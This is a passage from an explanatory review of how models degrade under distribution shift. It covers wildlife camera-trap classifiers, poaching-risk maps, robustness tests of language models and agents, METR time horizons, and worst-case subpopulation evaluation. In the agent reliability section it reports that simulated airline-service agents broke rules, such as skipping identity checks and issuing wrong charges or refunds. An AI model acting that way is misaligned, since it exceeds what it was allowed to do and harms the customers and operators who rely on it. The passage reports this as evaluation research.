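Errors that differ between sites can look like differences in wildlife. Suppose two reserves each yield 1,000 animal photographs over the same period, and 200 of them show deer. An ecologist uses the number of deer photographs as a rough index of abundance. At the first reserve, which supplied training data, the model recognises 90% of the deer. At the second it recognises 60%. At both, it mistakes 1% of other animals for deer. The expected counts are

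first reserve: 0.90 × 200 + 0.01 × 800 = 188;

second reserve: 0.60 × 200 + 0.01 × 800 = 128.

The second reserve appears to have 32% fewer deer, and a longer survey would only make the ecologist more confident in this difference. If the ecologist had moved the cameras from the first kind of site to the second from one year to the next, the same error would have looked like a decline in the deer population.

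The model can instead overcount a rare species. Say 20 of the 1,000 photographs at each reserve show a lynx, and the model again recognises 90% of them at the first reserve and 60% at the second. If it also mistakes 1% of other animals for lynx at the first reserve and 5% at the second, the counts are 28 and 61. Lynx then seem more than twice as common at the second reserve, although the same number of photographs show them at both.

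An ecologist who knows the model's recall r and false-positive rate f at a site can correct the error. If the model labels a share s of the photographs as deer, the true share is (s − f)/(r − f). This formula gives 20% at both reserves. With the first reserve's rates, it gives 13% at the second, so the ecologist needs some expert labels from the new site.

Occupancy models are especially sensitive to false positives, since a single detection can mark a species as present. If a species is absent and the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting it in each of 300 independent photographs, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Standard occupancy models account for missed detections but not false ones, and *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* warns that misidentifications can therefore inflate occupancy estimates.

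Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, tested how much such errors matter by running the same analyses on experts' labels and on models' labels. In both Kenya and Nepal, the number of species per camera was nearly the same with either kind of label. Results for individual species were less reliable. In Nepal, the experts' labels showed that nilgai, a large antelope, were more widespread outside a national park than inside it, but none of the models' labels reproduced this. In Kenya, Grant's gazelle appeared to respond to human settlements in many sets of model labels, an effect that the experts' labels did not clearly support. The models had probably confused it with the more common Thomson's gazelle. The training and test pictures came from the same cameras, so these errors arose without a change of site.

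The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) describes a comparison by Thornton and colleagues at three study sites. For most mammals, species distribution maps based on AI labels closely resembled those based on expert labels. A model can miss many pictures of a common animal and still detect it at every site where it lives. Experts can then concentrate on the doubtful cases. Haucke and colleagues developed a method that selects recordings and photographs for review by how much each answer would reduce uncertainty about occupancy. Its results were close to those from fully labelled data, and it required far fewer reviews than untargeted checking.

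### Recent image and sound models

Today's wildlife models are trained on images from far more cameras than Beery's ten. SpeciesNet, a Google model that distinguishes nearly 2,500 categories, was trained on over 65 million images. It works with MegaDetector, a separate model that locates animals in a picture without naming the species. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports results on camera-trap projects held out of training. The system found 99.4% of the images that contained animals. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct, so it gave the correct species about 78% of the time. When it doesn't name a species, it can give a broader label such as a genus or family, according to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026).

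Fergus compared SpeciesNet with DeepFaune, a European model from a French-led consortium, and with two versions of DeepFaune he had retrained on 28 classes of British animals. The test used 20,212 photographs from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project. His first selection included 1,039 exact copies of images in his own training archive, and he removed every burst that contained one. The coarser score in the table accepts broad labels such as "squirrel".

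| Model | Exact species correct | Coarser label correct | Empty pictures labelled as animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 7.4% |
| DeepFaune | 56.5% | 91.4% | 11.3% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 29.7% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 29.7% |

The low scores for exact species mostly reflect the labels the models use. DeepFaune has no separate labels for red and grey squirrels, and SpeciesNet often gave only a broad label such as "rabbit and hare family". Retraining on British animals solved that problem but led version 1.2 to label 407 roe deer pictures as fallow deer, although the test contained no fallow deer. Version 1.3, which started from a newer general-purpose image model, made this mistake 126 times.

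These results support the view that large, varied training sets have narrowed the gap, especially for finding animals. The latest MegaDetector found about 97% of the animals in Fergus's photographs, while the detector it replaced in his system, a fine-tuned version of DeepFaune's, found 84%. The comparison somewhat favours MegaDetector because an earlier version of it had proposed the boxes that people then corrected. Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Version 1.2's recipe did as well on the MammalWeb pictures with a tenth of the British training images as with all of them. The newer starting model raised accuracy by about 2 points, but that gain disappeared on a smaller set of 1,850 pictures from contributors with no known overlap with the training archive.

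The gap remains in version 1.2, which had a macro F1 of 0.99 on held-out crops from Fergus's own archive and 0.85 on MammalWeb, even with coarser labels. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the MammalWeb test includes empty pictures and has only three photographs for some species.

Averages over many cameras also hide large differences in accuracy between cameras. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a general model for recognising living things, on images from 546 cameras, giving it a list of the species to expect at each one. Its accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

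In a comparison of 20 cameras, simple retraining on each camera's past photographs lowered average accuracy on later ones from 75.8% to 53.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of pictures of some species and to changes in animals and backgrounds between periods. A method that adjusted fewer of the model's parameters and compensated for rare species raised accuracy to 82.2%.

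BirdNET, from Cornell University and Chemnitz University of Technology, and Google's Perch are two widely used models for wildlife sound. As Koh and colleagues point out, a fixed recorder has its own background noise and mix of species, so a model can learn the same shortcut. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) compared birdsong in a Zambezi Valley savanna with recordings from three zoo habitats. Some false detections had confidence scores too high for a threshold to remove, but a filter based on which species occur at the location removed them. Scores also changed substantially once the test data shared no recordings with the training data. The case for caution with sound models rests on this kind of evidence, not on a measured drop in performance for BirdNET or Perch at new sites.

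### Poaching maps and ranger patrols

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) divides a park into squares of one square kilometre and predicts where rangers will find signs of poaching. It uses features such as terrain, roads, villages and earlier patrols. To check a prediction, a ranger has to visit the place, and may still miss a hidden snare.

PAWS learns from patrol records, which have selective labels because rangers record nothing about places they never visit. Even when rangers visit a place and find nothing, that is weak evidence that no snares are there. Suppose poachers set snares in 40% of squares everywhere, and rangers find them 80% of the time on thorough patrols and 20% of the time on brief ones. Poaching would then be recorded in 32% of the thoroughly patrolled squares and 8% of the briefly patrolled ones. A model fitted to these records would rate the thoroughly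 patrolled squares four times as risky, and rangers following it would go back to them. Those ratings would also improve the model's score on a held-out test drawn from the same records.

Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, reduced this bias by combining several models, each of which ignored "nothing found" records below a different level of patrol effort. This raised the AUROC on later records by 0.10 on average. But those records had the same gaps, so the researchers also needed to send rangers to places they rarely patrolled.

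The first field tests took place in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. In one, rangers were sent to two predicted hotspots for a month, without a comparison group. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes a second, which lasted eight months and covered 27 areas with high or low predicted risk. Xu and colleagues then ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They selected areas with little past patrolling, sorted them into three risk groups and did not tell the rangers which group each area was in. In Srepok they chose five blocks of nine square kilometres from each group, partly using the park manager's criteria, such as closeness to roads. The table shows how many of the patrolled squares were ones where rangers found poaching.

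| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | None found |

The risk groups are in the right order in all four tests, but the Ugandan results are harder to interpret because rangers walked farther in high-risk squares. They covered about 5.0 km per high-risk square, compared with 2.1 km per medium-risk and 2.5 km per low-risk square, which could explain part of the difference between groups. Per 100 km of patrol, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk, 10.4 medium-risk and 5.2 low-risk squares, though this measure is somewhat unfair to the high-risk group because it doesn't count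 a second find in the same square.

The first Srepok test is more convincing because effort was similar in every group, at 2.3 to 2.8 km per square. For every 100 km patrolled, rangers found poaching in 13.5 high-risk squares, 4.5 medium-risk squares and no low-risk squares. Xu and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.007 for the two Srepok tests. But those tests treat every square as independent, and neighbouring squares in one block probably share poachers, so the true uncertainty is larger.

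Rangers in Srepok also removed over 1,000 snares in the first month, when they usually removed 200 or 300. That increase is weaker evidence for the model than the comparison between risk groups, because the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016 and there was no similar park without PAWS to compare with. Xu and colleagues themselves criticise the first Queen Elizabeth test for relying on historical averages.

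The researchers trained a separate model on each park's records, so the tests support predictions for later months and rarely visited parts of the same park, but not for other parks. Xu and colleagues advise against a universal model because landscapes and poaching patterns differ too much between parks.

Patrols in neglected areas also improve the records for the next model, but only if the patrols continue. Xu and colleagues suggest that rangers could deliberately visit squares where the model is uncertain. Their proposed route planner instead gives uncertain squares less weight, so that patrols are more likely to find snares. They calculate that this improves detection by 30% on average, but they score the routes using the model's own predictions and uncertainties. If rangers followed such routes for years, the places with the fewest records would still have the fewest.

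## Reworded and repeated questions for language models

Researchers can leave every picture from one camera out of a wildlife model's training data and test the model on those pictures, but nobody can do the equivalent for a general-purpose language model, because outsiders can rarely tell which benchmark questions were in its training data. Users also keep finding new tasks for these models. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, point out that people can steer them with their own instructions, examples, documents and software tools, which blurs the line between development and deployment. They examined more than 50 biomedical models and found no robustness tests for about 31% of them. For a third of the models, the evidence was consistent performance on several datasets, whose relationship to one another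 is generally unknown. Developers had tested only about 10% of the models on data from an external site.

One solution is to use questions written after the model's training data ends. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) tested a model with a reported cutoff of October 2023 on a mathematics exam that first appeared online in May 2024. But an exam is no longer new once developers collect training data for the next model.

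Evaluators therefore often reword an existing question, rearrange its options or ask it again, while keeping the required answer or skill the same. A model that has the skill should do about as well as before, whatever its training data contained. If it does worse, either it was relying on some feature of the original question or the change made the question harder, and a good study tries to tell these apart.

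### Removing the correct option

Suhana Bedi and colleagues made a change of this kind in a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that they took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert confirmed that the new option was the only correct choice in 68 of the questions. Bedi told PsyPost that most models had struggled with clinical decision support in her team's earlier work, and that the team suspected such tasks required more than pattern matching.

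According to PcMed Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*, the study tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and asked each to write out its reasoning. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that accuracy fell substantially, with DeepSeek getting 6 of 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. How far each model's accuracy fell also depends on how many of the 68 it got right with the original options. The 20-question gap between DeepSeek and Llama is too large to be luck, so the models differed greatly in how well they handled the new option.

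The change probably also made the questions harder. A model can choose the best of several diagnoses just by comparing them, whereas to choose "None of the other answers" it has to be confident that all the others are wrong. Doctors need that skill too, since the right diagnosis may be missing from their first list. But a model can lack it and still know the medicine the original question tested, so the errors do not prove that its earlier answers came from pattern matching.

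### Medical questions without their images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft ran a more varied set of tests in *The Illusion of Readiness*. They used questions that pair a short case description with one or more images, taken from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. The researchers first removed the images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
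|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same on the full JAMA questions but almost 8 points apart when the images were removed, much as D'Amour's retrained models differed only on stress tests. The text of many questions may be enough to answer them, so a high score without images is not suspicious in itself.

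Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, still far above the 20% expected from random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well without the image. GPT-4o scored only 3.4%, mostly because it declined to answer, which is the safest response when a scan is missing but counts as an error in an accuracy score.

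In a further test, the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the chance rate, so the original set of options must have helped it guess. It may have memorised the published questions or learned how question writers choose wrong options. With the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because unrelated options are easy to rule out.

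The evidence on option order is weaker. When GPT-5 was not given the image, shuffling the options lowered its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, which Gu and colleagues interpret as reliance on position. With the image, shuffling raised its accuracy by 4.6 points, which they attribute partly to random variation. These changes amount to 10 and 8 questions out of 175, so chance could account for much of either one.

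In the last numerical test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Both models still answered correctly about half the time, well above chance. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

All these models now have successors. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy under the altered conditions improved modestly from one generation to the next. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max by adding contradictory information to medical cases. In 5 of 40 cases, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement after the change, while the other three models remained correct. All four did equally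 well at recognising the most urgent problem. The newer Gemini model thus avoided some of GPT-5's errors, but none of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

Google researchers did test those models, on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) compiled 544 questions in text and images for *Humanity's First Exam*. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout.

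The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra). When they counted a success in any of four tries, all five models reached 100%. The failures on this exam were therefore mostly inconsistent performance on questions the models could answer. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers by all 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

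These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They gave each candidate question four times to each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a reader.

The filter was not very strict, however. If each of the five models had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Some questions could have entered the exam because of a single chance error. Selection also affects comparisons between models, since it favors questions that the five screening models tend to get wrong, and later models may not share those weaknesses.

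### From one correct answer to five

Suppose a model answers correctly 96% of the time and a user needs five correct answers in a row. If errors are independent and equally likely every time, the probability is

0.96⁵ = 0.815, or about 82%.

But a model's errors are usually concentrated on certain questions. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly on one try. Its ordinary score is the average of p over all questions, and the share of questions it gets right five times out of five is the average of p⁵. The table shows three models with the same ordinary score.

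| Chance of a correct answer | One try | All five tries | Majority of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% on every question | 96% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 100% on nine tenths of questions, 60% on the rest | 96% | 91% | 97% |
| 100% on 96% of questions, 0% on the rest | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The average of the fifth powers is never less than the fifth power of the average, so 82% is the lowest possible figure for repeated tries at the same questions. The pattern matters in practice because asking five times and taking the majority answer removes nearly all of the first model's errors but none of the third's, as the last column shows.

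A model that misunderstands a phrase or can't make out a detail in an image tends to make the same error next time. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which used exam questions about a method of managing software projects, found that models' overall scores varied by no more than 1.6 points between runs. But a model could answer consistently and still be systematically wrong about particular items, for example by misreading restrictive wording. A stable score over repeated runs is therefore no evidence that the remaining errors are harmless or random.

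Changing a question's wording can reveal errors that repeating it does not. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 elementary science questions, using 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. It scored how reliably a single combination identifies the questions that are hard for a model. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.65, where 1 would mean that the choice of combination makes no difference. Even some accurate models were unstable. The largest models tested had about 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial systems, which may be more stable.

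### Agents that act on their answers

Consistency matters more when a language model works as an agent, taking actions through software instead of only answering questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two benchmarks to evaluate agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds.

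The researchers ran every task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Two agents can both have 80% accuracy but differ in consistency. If one succeeds in four out of five runs on every task, its consistency is 0.36. If the other always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its consistency is 1, and a company could give it only the tasks it can do. An agent that fails at everything would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

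Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways. From run to run, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where they could, so other sources, such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers, caused much of the variation.

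They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. Most agents coped well with failing tools and new formats. Paraphrases caused more trouble, though the effect varied widely between models and the latest ones generally did somewhat better. The measure for paraphrases is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An unstable agent can therefore get a perfect score if, for example, rewording makes it fail ten tasks it solved in their original wording and solve ten it had failed.

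Over the 24 months that the models span, Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in an overall score that combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence. Progress was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Some components improved clearly. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates better, and the newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

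The evidence for these trends comes from only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. For τ-bench, the researchers kept 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Accuracy and measured calibration improved on the corrected set, since the full benchmark had penalised agents for confident answers that were right. Such errors matter most when a model is nearly perfect. If 4% of a test's answer key is wrong, a flawless model scores 96%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) therefore describes cleaned versions of existing benchmarks, which evaluators can use to find the hardest level at which a model gets everything right.

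### Time horizons at higher success rates

The required success rate can change a headline result by a large factor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a widely quoted measure of progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time:

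ln(P / (1 − P)) = k × ln(h / t),

where P is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's report on GPT-5, quoted in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), gives a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points make k about 0.81. With that k, the curve gives a horizon of about 9 minutes at 90% success and half a minute at 99%.

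The last figure is an extrapolation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that estimating a 99% horizon reliably would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in that range, where a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

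A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on those with mixed results, it would complete about 34% of all the tasks in five out of five attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, that figure would be 3%. An employer who can identify the tasks GPT-5 always completes can rely on it for those, but the time horizon doesn't show which they are.

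Horizons have since grown quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons stayed the same, a model would reach a given task length at 80% success about nine months after one first reached it at 50%. By the extrapolated curve, the delay for 99% success would be nearly two and a half years. Stricter reliability requirements would therefore delay the use of AI for a task but not rule it out.

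The kind of task matters even more than the success rate. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception.

### Failures that have disappeared and failures that remain

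Broad training has fixed many of the failures that critics once cited, without a special remedy for each. SimpleBench has over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, designed so that people without special knowledge would beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%. Its makers have now crossed out their statement that people outperform every model they tested. The sample of people is small, but the change fits the results of Humanity's First Exam. When Kelly and colleagues wrote that exam in mid-2026, they kept only questions that at least one of their five screening models got wrong. The best models get nearly all of them right on a single try.

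Progress has been slower in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or the regions of a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and programming, scored 3.5%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions about images, all of which people can solve. The best of eight models answered 65.6% of them correctly within three tries. Both benchmarks concentrate on known weaknesses, so their scores are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will run into one. But they show that excellent results in one area do not guarantee even basic competence in another.

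Work that requires judgement is also harder for models than work with checkable answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

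In medicine, average results are now very strong. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in Science in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right on 80% and the physicians on 47%. Asking questions and ordering tests is much closer to a doctor's work than choosing from a list of options, so the weaknesses Bedi and Gu found in multiple-choice tests are not a reason to dismiss the result.

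The study used simulated cases, so it left other things untested. Real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and leave before their test results arrive. Many have nothing seriously wrong, and a system that looks for rare diseases could send them for unnecessary tests. An average over cases also doesn't show whether the system would reach the same diagnosis if a patient described the same illness in different words. In the Thai eye clinics described earlier, a system with excellent retrospective results at first rejected a fifth of the nurses' photographs. It would take a trial with real patients to find out whether MAI-DxO has similar problems and whether its diagnoses improve patients' health.

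## Tests that look for failures before deployment

A trial with real patients is slow and expensive, and it exposes them to any faults the model has. Evaluators can look for many of those faults beforehand. The tests they can run depend on what they know about where the model will be used.

| What the evaluator has | Test | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled test cases with known groups | Score each group separately | The error rate in each large group | Groups that are small or that nobody recorded |
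| A particular change in mind | Simulate the change, or select test cases that imitate it | How much that change raises the error rate | Every other change |
| Unlabelled cases from the deployment site | Reweight the test results to match them | The error rate after a change in the mix of inputs | A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes |
| Labelled cases from the deployment site | Measure the error rate directly | Current performance there | Later changes, very rare failures and the effect on staff |

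Scoring a model separately on known groups is the easiest of these tests, but it can miss failures in combinations of groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied far more between combinations of age and race than between ages or races alone. But checking every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no facts about each patient produce 1,024 combinations, so a test of 10,000 patients averages fewer than ten per combination.

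### The worst-served tenth

Li and colleagues' solution is to measure the model's average loss on the worst-served fraction of cases, without naming any groups in advance. The evaluator chooses a set of variables Z, such as age, race and region, and a fraction α. Let μ(z) be the model's average loss among cases with Z = z. The worst-case subpopulation measure is the average of μ over the share α of cases where μ is highest:

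W_α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α m(t) dt,

where m(t) is the value of μ that a share t of the cases exceed.

Suppose Z divides the test cases into four groups. They make up 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the cases, and the model's error rates in them are 2%, 6%, 15% and 30%. The average error is

0.70 × 2% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.10 × 15% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%.

The worst-served tenth consists of the whole smallest group and half of the next smallest, so

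W_0.1 = (0.05 × 30% + 0.05 × 15%) / 0.10 = 22.5%.

The result depends heavily on α. It is 30% for the worst-served 5%, 16.5% for the worst-served 20% and 8.6% for the worst-served 50%. In the warfarin example, Li and colleagues suggest an α of 5%, because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up that share of the data. An evaluator can also start from the highest acceptable error and work out α. If the limit is 10%, α is about 41%. Every subpopulation at least that large meets the limit, but some smaller ones don't.

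W_0.1 is also an upper bound on the error after a shift, here 22.5%, provided that no group becomes more than ten times as common and the error rate within each group stays the same. The earlier bound, B times the test error, is looser, at 53%, because it ignores where the errors occur. The measure can also reverse a ranking based on average scores. Of the two models compared at the start, the one that scored 95% has an error rate of 50% in its worst-served tenth, while the one that scored 94% has an error rate of 6%.

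The choice of Z matters as much as the choice of α, and useful choices lie between two extremes. If Z is unrelated to the model's errors, every group has the average error and W_0.1 is 5.3%. If Z includes every detail of a case and its outcome, each error can form its own group. The worst-served tenth then contains all the errors, and W_0.1 is 53%, the same as the bound.

An evaluator sees only whether the model was right about each case, not how often it is wrong about cases of that kind. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the measure in several steps:

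1. Divide the test cases into equal parts and set one part aside. Use the others to train a second model that predicts the first model's loss from Z.
2. In the part set aside, find the share α of cases with the highest predicted loss and average those predictions.
3. Correct that average by adding the mean difference between actual and predicted loss among the same cases.
4. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

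If the second model predicts an error rate of 20% for the worst-served tenth and the actual rate among those cases is 24%, the corrected estimate is 24%. The estimate tends to be too low if the second model picks the wrong cases, because no other tenth has a higher average loss than the true worst one. It is also imprecise in small tests. With 1,000 cases, it rests on only 100 losses, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 14 points.

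Li and colleagues compared linear regression with three other kinds of model on the records of 4,788 warfarin patients, using all the inputs to define subgroups. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models even on the worst-served 5% of patients, which is a reason to prefer the simplest model. But the loss on that 5% was as much as six times the average.

They also compared four classifiers on the WILDS satellite images. The classifiers had nearly equal accuracy, between 59% and 61%, on images taken up to 2013. The table shows their average loss on those images and their results on images from 2016 to 2018. This loss penalises confident mistakes most.

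| Classifier | Average loss, older images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images of Africa | Loss, later images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, trained for invariance | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

The DenseNet trained for invariance had the lowest average loss on older images but was the least accurate model on later ones. CLIP WiSE-FT scored best on the worst-case measure, computed from the same older images, and was also the most accurate on later images. However, Li and colleagues included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had found it robust. Picking the best of four models once is modest evidence that the measure would identify a model not already known to be robust.

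OODSelect, described earlier, also finds badly served cases without naming groups, but it needs many models and labelled cases from the new site.

### Changing how often doctors order a test

The worst-served tenth may be a population that the model will never meet. A hospital may expect its patients to stay the same while its doctors start ordering more blood tests. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let one part of the process that generates the data change while the rest stays fixed. They divide the variables into three sets and write the data distribution as

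p(fixed) × p(changing | fixed) × p(rest | fixed, changing).

Only the middle factor may shift. To study test ordering, the fixed variables could be patients' ages and diseases, and the changing variable would be whether a doctor ordered the test.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are young and half are old, and doctors order a blood test for a fifth of each group. A model is wrong about 8% of young patients who had the test and 2% of those who didn't. It is wrong about 20% of old patients who had the test and 10% of those who didn't. Its average error rate is 7.6%. The 40% of patients for whom the model is wrong most often are all old, and a quarter of them had the test. Their error rate is 12.5%, close to the 12% that the hospital would see if young patients stopped coming.

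Subbaswamy and colleagues' method instead selects the worst-served 40% within each age group, so the mix of ages stays the same. The model is wrong about 10% of the selected patients, half of whom had the blood test. If nothing else differs, this is the error rate to expect at a hospital with the same patients where doctors test half of them.

The researchers checked the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, using data from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital. Doctors there ordered one laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital in the same network, with similar patients, doctors ordered it for 23%. In a sample of 10,000 held-out patients from the first hospital, the 39% the model served worst also had a testing rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on those patients was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

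That result is encouraging, but the comparison includes only one other hospital. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, because only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

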